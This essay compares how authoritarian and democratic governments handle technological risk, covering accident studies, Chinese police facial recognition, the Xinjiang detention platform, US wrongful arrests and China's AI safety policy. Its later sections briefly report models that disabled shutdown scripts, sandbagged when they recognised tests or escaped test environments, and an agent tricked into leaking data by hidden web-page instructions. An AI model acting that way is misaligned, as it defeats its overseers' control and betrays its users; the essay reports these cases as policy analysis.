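Passenger transport has unusually favourable conditions for safety under an authoritarian government. Unlike small coal mines, China's railways are under the central government's direct control, their high-speed trains are a matter of national prestige, and their serious crashes become public immediately.

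### Accident and disaster rates across countries

China's experience cannot show how authoritarian governments perform in general. *Predictors of Societal Accident Proneness Across 92 Countries* (2016) found that countries with many road deaths also tend to have many deaths at work and poor airline safety. Corruption and education each helped predict this tendency towards accidents. China has not always fitted the pattern. From late 2004 to August 2010, its airlines had no fatal crashes, while thousands of people a year died in its coal mines.

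Using data from 98 countries, Yamamura (2011) also found in *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters* that corruption makes industrial and transport disasters more likely. He suggests this is because unqualified people buy licences, and because corrupt officials prefer large construction projects to maintenance, since the projects offer more bribes. His model compares each country with itself over time and treats its level of democracy as fixed, so it cannot measure how the form of government affects the risk of disasters.

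A country's income may affect its risk of disasters more than its politics does. *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?* (Tselios and Tompkins) combined data on 224 countries from 1960 to 2016. Disasters became less likely as countries grew richer, though the effect was stronger for natural disasters than for technological ones. Political factors such as the ruling party's ideology made no clear difference.

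The closest Tselios and Tompkins came to comparing democracies with autocracies was a measure of "voice and accountability", which covers elections, free speech and the press. Countries that scored higher on it had more recorded natural disasters. Tselios and Tompkins suspect that this result reflects a problem with the governance data. Another possible explanation is that freer countries record more of their disasters, as they did with COVID-19 deaths.

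Ahlbom and Povitkina (2016), in *Gimme Shelter*, tested the effect of democracy more directly. They compared 125 countries by the average number of people who needed urgent help per natural disaster. Their measure of democracy combined free elections with how equally a society shares power, education and health care. They also scored each government from 0 to 10 on its control of corruption, its legal system and its civil service.

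They found that the effect of democracy depended on the quality of administration. They estimated that where administration scored 8, each extra point of democracy on a ten-point scale went with about 31% fewer people affected. At the average administration score of 5.35, it went with about 9% fewer, and where administration scored 2, with about 30% *more*. A free press and elections can lead voters to demand storm shelters that an incompetent or corrupt government may not build.

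The same study found no significant effect within countries over time, so it does not show that a country becomes safer when it becomes more democratic. Ahlbom and Povitkina reply that institutions change slowly and that shelters and roads last for decades. Their measure of democracy also includes fair access to health care and education, which could protect people even without elections.

Two cases from these studies show more directly how openness might help. In the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, about 7,000 classrooms collapsed and close to 10,000 schoolchildren died. Yamamura recounts that local officials offered money to bereaved parents who agreed not to bring up the quality of construction again, and that the central government told news organisations not to report on the schools. In Turkey, press criticism of the government after a series of disasters in the 1990s helped improve its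 response to an earthquake in 2003, according to Ahlbom and Povitkina. That improvement came only after earlier responses had failed.

### What remains of the effect of regime type

These studies offer little evidence that authoritarian rule by itself causes many more accidents. Income, education and competent administration matter at least as much, and China greatly reduced deaths in its mines without becoming more democratic.

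But corruption complicates that conclusion. Independent courts and newspapers help expose bribery, so democracy may reduce accidents partly by reducing corruption. A study comparing only equally corrupt countries would miss that benefit. Still, some democracies are very corrupt and some autocracies, such as Singapore, are not, so regime type is a poor measure of corruption.

The evidence is stronger on who can force a government to act. China's workplace reforms began when its leaders decided that accidents had become a problem, and the pressure on local officials came from their superiors. Many of those local officials apparently changed the reported count where they could. Workers in a democracy can use unions, courts and elections to press for safer conditions before the country's leaders take an interest, though they may also face years of official neglect.

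## Facial recognition and predictive policing in China

The control claim, that authoritarian governments deploy AI to watch their populations despite faults they know about, should be easiest to confirm in police surveillance. China's police have bought facial recognition on a huge scale, and in Xinjiang, in the far northwest, officials have used software to help choose people for detention camps. But a government that wants control may still test what it buys, and using a system that works as intended, however cruel the result, is not reckless in the sense used here.

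### Police purchases after unrest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news reports. They searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. In one August 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The researchers also collected the software that 7,837 facial-recognition companies had registered with the government.

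They then compared each prefecture, the level of government below a province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events in a quarter), police purchases rose the next quarter by 0.20 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 of a contract. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter.

Economic growth could explain the link between unrest and police purchases, since a booming city may have both more protests and more money for its police. Police might also buy early because they expect unrest, but purchases were only slightly higher before unrest and jumped just after it, which counts against this second explanation.

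To deal with both problems, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, but it has no obvious direct effect on whether police buy software. On days when unrest broke out elsewhere in China, local weather helped predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. An algorithm chose the best predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations. Unrest predicted from the weather raised police purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. That estimate is probably too high. It depends on how the algorithm randomly divides the data, and the median over 100 different divisions was 0.24, close to the result of the simple comparison.

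The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. In prefectures whose police had accumulated one standard deviation more facial recognition, weather that favours unrest had about a quarter less effect on it. Where police had also bought many cameras, the effect was less than half its usual size. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on purchases, because the police did not buy at random and researchers can count only the unrest that reached the news.

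The companies gained too. In the two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products (a 49% increase), around half of them for commercial customers. Such companies were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from another kind of government agency.

Beraja and colleagues did not measure how often the systems identified the wrong person, whether police tested them, or whether anyone had warned about their faults. Buying within three months of a protest is quick, but the product may still have been good. Chinese companies had the four most accurate facial-recognition algorithms in a US government test that the study cites. The study also did not compare China with a democracy, and police in democracies may well buy equipment after riots too. Its results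 show only half of the control claim, that a wish for control makes Chinese police buy AI.

### How the Xinjiang platform flagged people

By credible estimates, the Chinese government has held up to a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang in camps that it calls vocational training centres. Police in the region use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data about residents and sends officials the names of people to investigate. A subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform. Officers connect to it through a phone app, and Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* draws on a copy of that app that a German security company reverse-engineered in 2018.

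The platform collects data from street cameras, some with facial recognition, and from checkpoints and devices that identify nearby phones. It also tracks vehicles, electricity use and visits to petrol stations, and apparently draws on parcel delivery records. Officials add more by hand, including a person's blood type and height to the centimetre. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials on regular home visits, and the information they collected went into the platform.

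Much of the flagging seems to have followed simple rules. For example, if the driver of a car was not its registered owner, the platform prompted an officer to investigate. Using unusually large amounts of electricity, leaving one's home area without permission or staying abroad "for too long" could also lead to an investigation. The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

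Outsiders disagree about how much AI the platform uses. James Mulvenon, an American intelligence contractor, called it a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgment, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Human Rights Watch concluded from the app that the system may be less sophisticated than officials claimed, though it could not examine the central software. Everything known about individual cases is consistent with a long list of simple rules, so the platform is limited evidence of how China would handle a frontier model.

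In 2019 ICIJ published four secret bulletins that party officials in Xinjiang had circulated in June 2017. The Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reported that 4,122 people had used the same identity card to open and close an account at least three times. Bulletin No. 2 (2017) reported that 1,535 people from Xinjiang had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas.

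Bulletin No. 14 (2017) reports that the platform produced 24,412 names in southern Xinjiang between 19 and 25 June. Officials sent 15,683 of these people, or 64%, to "education and training", which meant the camps. They put 706 in criminal detention and 2,096 under surveillance, and listed another 5,508 as people they could not yet detain. The share sent to the camps ranged from 28% in Kizilsu prefecture to 75% in Hotan prefecture, so the outcome apparently depended a good deal on local officials. CETC had announced its contract only 15 months earlier.

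### What is known about its errors

Whether a person flagged by a system is a false positive depends on whom the system was meant to find. Chinese officials said that their technology targeted terrorists "with precision". Terrorism is so rare that even an excellent system would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that one in 10,000 of Xinjiang's 13 million Turkic Muslims, or 1,300 people, were planning violence. A system that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag 1,287 plotters and about 130,000 innocent people, so about 99% of its flags would be wrong.

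Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had picked out. It reports that officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining only about 10% of them, and did not accuse even these people of committing, supporting or planning violence. About four in five of that group were on the list because of a relative. One woman on the list, "Ms. T", had received four calls in March 2017 from a foreign number, which her sister answered when Human Rights Watch rang it.

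An error rate cannot be calculated from the list, because it covers only people whom officials detained in one part of one prefecture, and not those whom the platform flagged and officials then cleared. But if the purpose was to find violent people, nearly everyone on the list seems to have been a false positive.

Bulletin No. 14 describes six other problems that officials found when they checked the names. Some people had moved away, some phones and identity cards did not belong to the people using them, and some of the people flagged were dead but others were still using their documents. Most of these were failures to find the right person, and the bulletin does not discuss whether the people flagged were innocent. The party committee responded by ordering more checks. It described people who were hard to verify as "risks within risks" and told officials to pursue those they could not identify.

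It did not suspend the platform, which spread to other uses. Officials in one county used it to select politically reliable Uyghurs for factory work elsewhere in China. ICIJ's *New leak shows how China targets Uighurs in Xinjiang* describes a second leaked list, which gives the reasons for detaining more than 300 people and the decisions on whether to release them. Human Rights Watch found that this list repeatedly mentioned the platform. In January 2020, CETC was building a similar system in Yinchuan, in the Ningxia region, for about $43 million.

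### Whether officials could object

An official was supposed to investigate each name from the platform before anyone was detained. This could have caught many mistakes, but an official involved in the work told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that these checks had failed. Local areas had arrest quotas, so officials began detaining drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and "people who are lazy", and accused them of extremism. Later, worn out by the number of tasks, officials protected people by asking leading questions. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields and record that all was well as soon as he said yes.

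Senior officials used records that contained false accusations made to meet the quotas and falsely reassuring answers to the leading questions, much as their predecessors had used inflated harvest figures in 1958. The app also scored the officials using it on how well they completed their tasks, which gave them a reason to fill in the form regardless of what they had found.

Open refusal was dangerous. Wang Yongzhi, the party secretary of Yarkand county, released more than 7,000 of about 20,000 detainees on his own initiative. According to Quartz's *China sees online tributes to official who freed Uyghurs in Xinjiang*, he needed economic growth to win promotion and thought mass detention would make it impossible. In a leaked confession quoted by NDTV, he said he had feared that detaining so many people would "knowingly fan conflict and deepen resentment". The party expelled him in March 2018.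 Its announcement accused him of going against the central leadership's plan for Xinjiang and forming factions (Cao, 2018, *Xinjiang official removed, expelled*).

Officials could get into trouble for much less. A county employee told Radio Free Asia that about 300 officials and police in Yarkand were later judged "two-faced" because they "were nice to" people involved in a 2014 incident there. One was serving 20 years in prison, according to *Former Uyghur official confirmed serving jail sentence for 'two-faced' actions*.

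Wang objected to the policy of mass detention, and nothing suggests that he criticised the software. No leaked document shows an engineer or a police analyst telling superiors that the platform made too many mistakes. Staff may have had no such complaints, or they may have kept quiet after seeing what happened to Wang. Xinjiang offers strong evidence that the party punished dissent over the camps, but very little evidence of how it treats technical advice.

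### Deliberate harm and negligence

Most of the harm in Xinjiang was deliberate. The platform flagged people for calling relatives abroad or studying the Quran because officials considered this suspicious. Officials wrote that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness was useful to the state, because people who cannot tell what is forbidden are always afraid. If she is right, a more accurate system might have served the government less well.

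The Chinese government rejects this account, calling the leaked documents "pure fabrication" and saying that the centres had ended terrorism in the region. If counterterrorism was its real aim, the case for negligence is much stronger, because a counterterrorism system that mainly detains peaceful people has failed badly, and the party committee had evidence of faulty data within the first weeks of mass use.

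Only part of this was reckless as defined here. Officials who acted on mismatched identity cards and unchecked forms were careless about whom they detained. But better testing would not have saved Ms. T, because she was the person the platform was meant to find. A government could use AI to repress people while taking great technical care, so Xinjiang is much better evidence that the Chinese government will use AI this way than that it will release a dangerous model by accident.

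### Which governments buy surveillance systems

Democracies buy these systems too. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found that at least 75 of 176 countries used AI for surveillance, including 51% of advanced democracies and 37% of closed autocracies. Much of that difference is probably because rich countries can afford more technology, and Feldstein's index did not separate lawful uses from abusive ones.

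Chinese companies supplied 63 of the countries in Feldstein's index, and American companies supplied 32. In a later study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. American exports did not show the same pattern. A buyer's wish for control therefore seems to matter outside China too. These studies count purchases and deals, so they cannot show whether autocratic buyers test systems less than democratic ones.

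### Wrongful arrests in the United States

American police have arrested people by mistake after using facial recognition carelessly. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours because software had wrongly matched his old driving licence photograph to a shoplifter in a security video. That June the police chief, James Craig, said that the technology would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers used it alone. The department's policy already prohibited this, and the department kept using the software. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after another false match.

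The police wanted the right suspect, knew that the software often gave them the wrong one, and failed to make officers follow the safeguard. This is closer to recklessness than most of what happened in Xinjiang. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had also reported in 2019 that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Black and East Asian faces than for white ones.

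In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. It also found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people with no evidence other than a match. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because many departments do not tell defendants that they used the software. More cases have come out since, including that of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee who spent more than five months in jail in 2025 over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she said she had never visited.

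Williams could sue, and Detroit settled in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000, barred arrests based only on a facial recognition match, and agreed to review its cases back to 2017. The settlement came more than four years after his arrest and too late to prevent Woodruff's. City councils sometimes acted sooner. San Francisco banned its agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, before any wrongful arrest had become public, and more than a dozen other cities followed.

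But some of these limits did not last. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 and partly lifted the ban in 2022. In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that a private camera network had been sending the city's police live alerts about wanted people, although the city's rules did not allow this kind of general scanning. Congress has passed no law on police use of the technology.

British courts have looked more directly at testing. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The European Union went further in February 2025 by banning most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious crimes and missing people. It also banned software that uses profiling alone to predict whether someone will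 commit a crime, which would cover much of what the Xinjiang platform did.

The American record has worsened where the government most wants control. Since 2025, immigration officers have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people on the street by their faces. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said officials had told him that an officer could trust a match over a birth certificate. If so, federal officers were relying on a technology whose errors had been publicly known for five years, and had dropped the rule that police departments adopted because of those errors. The pressure to control a population can evidently make a democracy careless too, though in this case a legislator was able to learn of the practice and object publicly.

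### China's rules of 2025

China has also put limits on facial recognition. A law professor in Hangzhou sued a wildlife park that required visitors to scan their faces, and in 2021 a court ordered the park to delete his data. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the police ministry later issued national rules, the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), which took effect on 1 June 2025.

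The rules require anyone who uses facial recognition to have a specific purpose and a real need for it, to tell people what will happen to their data, and to assess the risks beforehand. An organisation may not make a face scan the only way to prove one's identity if another method would work. Nobody may install facial recognition cameras in hotel rooms, changing rooms or toilets. Anyone who stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the authorities within 30 working days.

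Press reports disagreed about whether China's facial recognition rules cover the police. According to the headline of *China Limits Private Use of Facial Recognition* (Crouse, 2025), the rules exempt security agencies, while Gülen (2025) wrote that they leave the position of state agencies unclear. Gülen's account is closer to the text of the rules, which exempt outright only those who process facial data for research or to train algorithms. The duties apply to any "organization or individual" that decides how to use the data, which on a plain reading includes a police force.

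In practice, data protection rules restrict the police very little. Other laws can override the duty to inform people and the limits on storing and sending their data. Facial recognition in public places must be necessary for public security, a condition police cameras will almost always meet. The police are also among the authorities that enforce the rules, so a citizen may have to file a complaint about the police with the police. The police ministry has separate working rules for supervising public-security video systems, according to Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025).

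The rules do have some effect on companies. Bird & Bird reported in July 2025 that officials in Chongqing had penalised one for illegally collecting facial data. But the government had softened its 2023 draft, partly to avoid what Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025) calls "excessive regulatory restraints". China therefore regulates facial recognition seriously, but mostly where the risk comes from someone other than the state. San Francisco's ban, by contrast, applied to the city's police but not to private companies.

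### Language models in censorship and policing

Chinese censors have started to use language models, which can recognise a political complaint even when it contains no banned word. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples for a model that sorts online posts for censorship, with entries as recent as December 2024. One was a businessman's complaint about corrupt local police. A model trained to remove such posts would delete the bad news that a ruler has most difficulty hearing, faster than human censors could.

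Some Chinese officials have used ChatGPT, an American product. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a user, apparently connected to a Chinese government body, who had asked ChatGPT to help with a proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs and others whom police considered high-risk. In February 2026 it described another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had used ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign to harass critics abroad. These cases show that officials adopted language models for political control within a few years of the models' appearance, as they had with facial recognition, but not whether the police had tested the tools they were planning or using.

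American police mostly use language models for paperwork. Draft One, which the police equipment company Axon launched in 2024, writes a first draft of an officer's report from body camera audio. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police that year not to use such tools, because an officer might swear to a mistake without noticing it. Many departments elsewhere adopted them anyway. In a test in Heber City, Utah, the software picked up a Disney film playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose when AI helped write a report and to keep the first draft, so that defence lawyers can compare it with the final version.

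Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance led to an open conflict with the government in 2026. A Chinese company that refused a similar request from the police would have no independent court to protect it.

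## How China's leaders have treated advice on AI risk

Chinese scientists have warned of catastrophic risks from AI since at least the late 2010s. The government has not silenced the best known of them, and some now advise it. They have fared better than the Wuhan doctors who warned about COVID-19, but that does not show that leaders follow their advice. To find out whether leaders do, one has to trace the warnings from the scientists to the leaders' own statements, and then to rules that companies must obey.

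### Four advisers and their access

Andrew Yao is the only scientist in China to have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He leads the College of AI at Tsinghua University, and Xi Jinping has sent him a public letter praising his scientific work. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao said that people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

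*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, as an important outside adviser to the State Council. He chaired a committee that advised the science ministry and in 2021 published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who also works at Tsinghua, led the drafting of similar principles in 2019.

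Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, had the most direct access to China's leaders. In April 2025 he briefed the Politburo, the 24 officials at the top of the Communist Party. He first spoke publicly about the safety of frontier AI that July, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. He told the World AI Conference that month that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that deploying AI faster might give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight.

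Singer and colleagues explain that academics often bring policy ideas to China's leaders, and that university presidents are generally party officials. Such advisers can reach people an ordinary engineer never could, but they also have positions they could lose.

### An association without laboratories

Britain invited China to its November 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for AI safety. Chinese experts wanted China to have one too. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up their own institutes during 2024, and some created websites that claimed to represent China's national institute.

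The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in Paris in February 2025. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose between them. Fu presented it as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes. In July 2025 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, confirmed that the government had supported its creation.

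The association is much weaker than its British counterpart, which tests models itself and started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In mid-2025 the Chinese association had no staff or budget of its own that outsiders could identify, and its website was only in English. Some of its members tested models, but the association did not. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one.

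Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions, but they still call this a significant victory for scientists who had long warned of catastrophe. At the launch, the founders called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

### From the Politburo briefing to Xi's 2026 speech

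The party's Central Committee made AI safety a formal goal in July 2024, when it called for a system to supervise and regulate it. It listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, but the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations but did not mention loss of control.

The language changed after Zheng's briefing to the Politburo in April 2025. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. In January 2026 Xi raised the danger of losing control at another Politburo session, this time about future technologies in general.

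On 17 July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) repeated the April 2025 list of monitoring, warning and emergency systems, and promised to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the original Chinese he went a little further, saying that the faster AI advances, the more promptly these measures must improve.

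This was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech. Chinese officials had said for years that AI should be "controllable", but that word can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" more clearly suggests a system that misbehaves. But Arcesati was not sure that Xi meant what Western safety researchers mean. An essay published in the party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech had treated human control broadly, including the preservation of people's own judgment.

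Loss of control got one sentence in a speech mostly about growth, international cooperation and help for developing countries. The official summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), omits that sentence but keeps the statement that AI must always be under human control. The ministry probably did not consider the sentence one of the main points. It was not hiding it, since the government published the full text the same day.

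The order of events and the wording of a later official document both suggest that the scientists had some influence. In September 2026 the standards committee TC260 wrote that AI was showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and asked whether its progress would exceed human "prediction and control". Zheng had used almost the same words 14 months earlier. The match does not prove that he was the source, because stock phrases circulate widely in Chinese policy, but his concern had become an official one.

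Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives a different explanation in the DigiChina collection. She writes that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while China's models lagged behind American ones, and took it more seriously as the gap narrowed. Both explanations may be right, since leaders are more likely to listen to a warning about something their own companies are about to build.

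### Which rules are binding

China's binding rules deal mostly with political content and harm to consumers. Catastrophic risks appear mainly in documents that companies are free to ignore.

| Instrument | Binding on AI developers? | Main harms covered |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules (2023) | Yes, for services offered to the public | Political content, discrimination, privacy |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | No | Nearly everything, including loss of control and illegal content |
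| Revised Cybersecurity Law (in force January 2026) | Its AI provisions add no new duties | AI risks in general terms |
| Ethics review measures (April 2026) | Yes | Ethical risks of research projects |
| AI companion rules (in force July 2026) | Yes | Emotional harm, especially to children |
| Experts' draft AI laws | No | Threats to life, rights and national security |

China's generative AI rules require companies to complete a security assessment before publicly launching chatbots that could influence public opinion, and to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed this process. Singer and colleagues describe the assessments as mainly a way to prevent politically sensitive output. A 2024 TC260 document on conducting them listed 31 risks, starting with violations of "socialist core values", and called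 for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It also told developers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these.

The government could add tests for dangerous capabilities to this process, and Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing of this kind. But the rules exempt models that a company uses only internally or for research, so the tests would come too late if a model escaped its developers' control before release.

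TC260 writes the AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and has updated it every year. Version 1.0, in 2024, covered flaws in AI systems and dangers in their use. Version 2.0, in September 2025, added wider effects such as job losses and introduced a principle on preventing loss of control (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026 and gives much more attention to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

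TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately did worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real computer systems. TC260 proposes work on common principles for catastrophic risks but makes promoting innovation the "first priority".

The same framework lists illegal content as a risk and foreign export controls as a threat to supply chain safety, so it still mixes political and technical concerns.

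The law professor Wen Yuheng said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark. TC260 can also turn the framework's ideas into technical standards. In May 2026 its AI safety group discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting of more than 350 people, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). A separate 90-page TC260 report on agents identified 11 threats and proposed eight standards, six of them for the next year or two.

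China's legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the change as mainly a policy signal. It created no new obligations for AI developers and did not address specific dangers such as the use of AI in cyberattacks.

In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies required universities, research institutes and companies to have ethics committees review AI projects before they start. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that exception. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. These measures matter for frontier AI because they apply before a product reaches the public. Their effect will depend on standards that government-linked institutes have yet to write, and on how willing a company's own committee is to stop a valuable project.

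China's final rules on AI companions, chatbots that offer continuing emotional interaction, came out in April 2026, after a public draft in December 2025. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares the two versions. The draft would have covered all human-like AI, while the final rules exempt tools such as tutoring bots. The draft would also have required a person to take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user talked about suicide. Under the final rules, companies need only take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

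Protections for children became stricter. Companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors, must provide different modes for different ages, and need a parent's consent for users under 14. So the government gave way on a safeguard that would have been expensive to run at scale but tightened protections that were popular and fairly cheap, a choice that any kind of government might make.

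Three groups of legal scholars have proposed a general law on AI. The latest proposal, from Nanjing University in April 2026, would prohibit large-scale unlawful surveillance, regulate high-risk systems and limit how the state itself uses AI. The State Council had planned to prepare an AI law in 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from its 2025 plan. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued against a comprehensive law, one of which said that "conditions are not ripe". When version 2.0 of the framework appeared, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that academic debate seemed to have little influence on policy.

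### The case that China takes safety seriously

Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, made this case in an August 2025 *Time* essay, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* He pointed to the Politburo's warning, to a national emergency plan that lists AI alongside epidemics and cyberattacks, and to the safety assessments required before release. He also wrote that China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined, and that regulators had removed more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules.

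Events since then have mostly supported his argument. Xi himself has spoken about loss of control, and TC260 has described specific ways a model could resist its operators. Chinese research on AI safety has also grown. By November 2025, Concordia AI had collected more than 700 technical papers on the subject by Chinese authors since April 2023. It released a new edition of its annual survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, in July 2026, according to the home page of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

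Chinese authorities have also warned the public quickly and openly about a new AI product. In March 2026 the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued its own advice, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The title soon passed a million views on the social network RedNote, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But these warnings were easy to give, because an Austrian programmer started OpenClaw and its faults didn't embarrass any Chinese officials. China's response to Fukushima was easier for the same reason, since the accident happened in Japan.

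The campaign that removed the 3,500 products was aimed largely at unregistered services and at tools for faking faces and voices or undressing people in photographs. It shows that the regulator can enforce rules on AI, but not that it has enforced any against a model with dangerous capabilities.

Concordia AI belongs to TC260's AI safety group and helped the Shanghai AI Laboratory write a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It depends on good relations with the institutions it assesses, so it is not a neutral observer. It still publishes unflattering findings, including the weakening of the companion rules. In May 2026 it reported that protection against misuse was improving in the frontier models it monitors, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

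### The sceptics' case

Sceptics reply that leaders can make speeches without acting on them. Lu wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the new language would lead to action, and that China still placed only modest requirements on the most general models. One state-affiliated think tank accepted that highly advanced AI might escape human control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Companies' voluntary commitments are also vague. The version that the association released in July 2025 dropped earlier references to agents and robots, and did not define the "frontier" risks that companies promised to prevent.

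The speeches also have a diplomatic purpose. The newsletter AI Under Heaven called the 2026 conference a "shopfront" where China presents its products and its ideas on governance to foreigners. Xi used his speech to promote the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) links that effort to the appeal of cheap, downloadable Chinese models. A country that wants others to rely on its AI has good reason to sound responsible. The Chinese association's English-only website is also consistent with a diplomatic purpose.

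Some sceptics object to what the Chinese government means by safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the official definition are unsafe by the standards of freer societies, and that the party's political goals limit what companies and scientists can do. By that definition, a regulator could rate a chatbot as safer for refusing to discuss a real accident.

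The statements have some practical effect. Chinese officials look to the leader for direction, so Xi's mention of loss of control makes the subject safer to study, fund and regulate. Companies pay attention too, as Samm Sacks of the think tank New America noted in DigiChina's collection. Rules adopted for diplomatic reasons can also be useful, because China will find it harder to win trust abroad if one of its models causes a disaster. Schaefer goes further in a commentary for Trivium China, treating tighter rules and a willingness to slow model releases as parts of a strategy for a decade-long competition.

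The sceptics have a stronger case about the rules themselves. More than a year after the Politburo's warning, none of the instruments in the table requires a developer to show that its model cannot resist being shut down or help someone make a biological weapon. The two sides disagree mainly about what this means. Concordia AI thinks China builds standards first and binding rules later, while sceptics expect the binding rules never to come.

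### What the 70% target implies

In August 2025 the State Council published a plan called AI Plus, which aims to put AI into most parts of the economy and government. Its target is for more than 70% of users to have adopted smart devices, AI agents and similar products by 2027, rising to 90% by 2030, though it doesn't specify which users. The plan also calls for work on problems such as false output and algorithmic discrimination, but it has no numerical target for safety.

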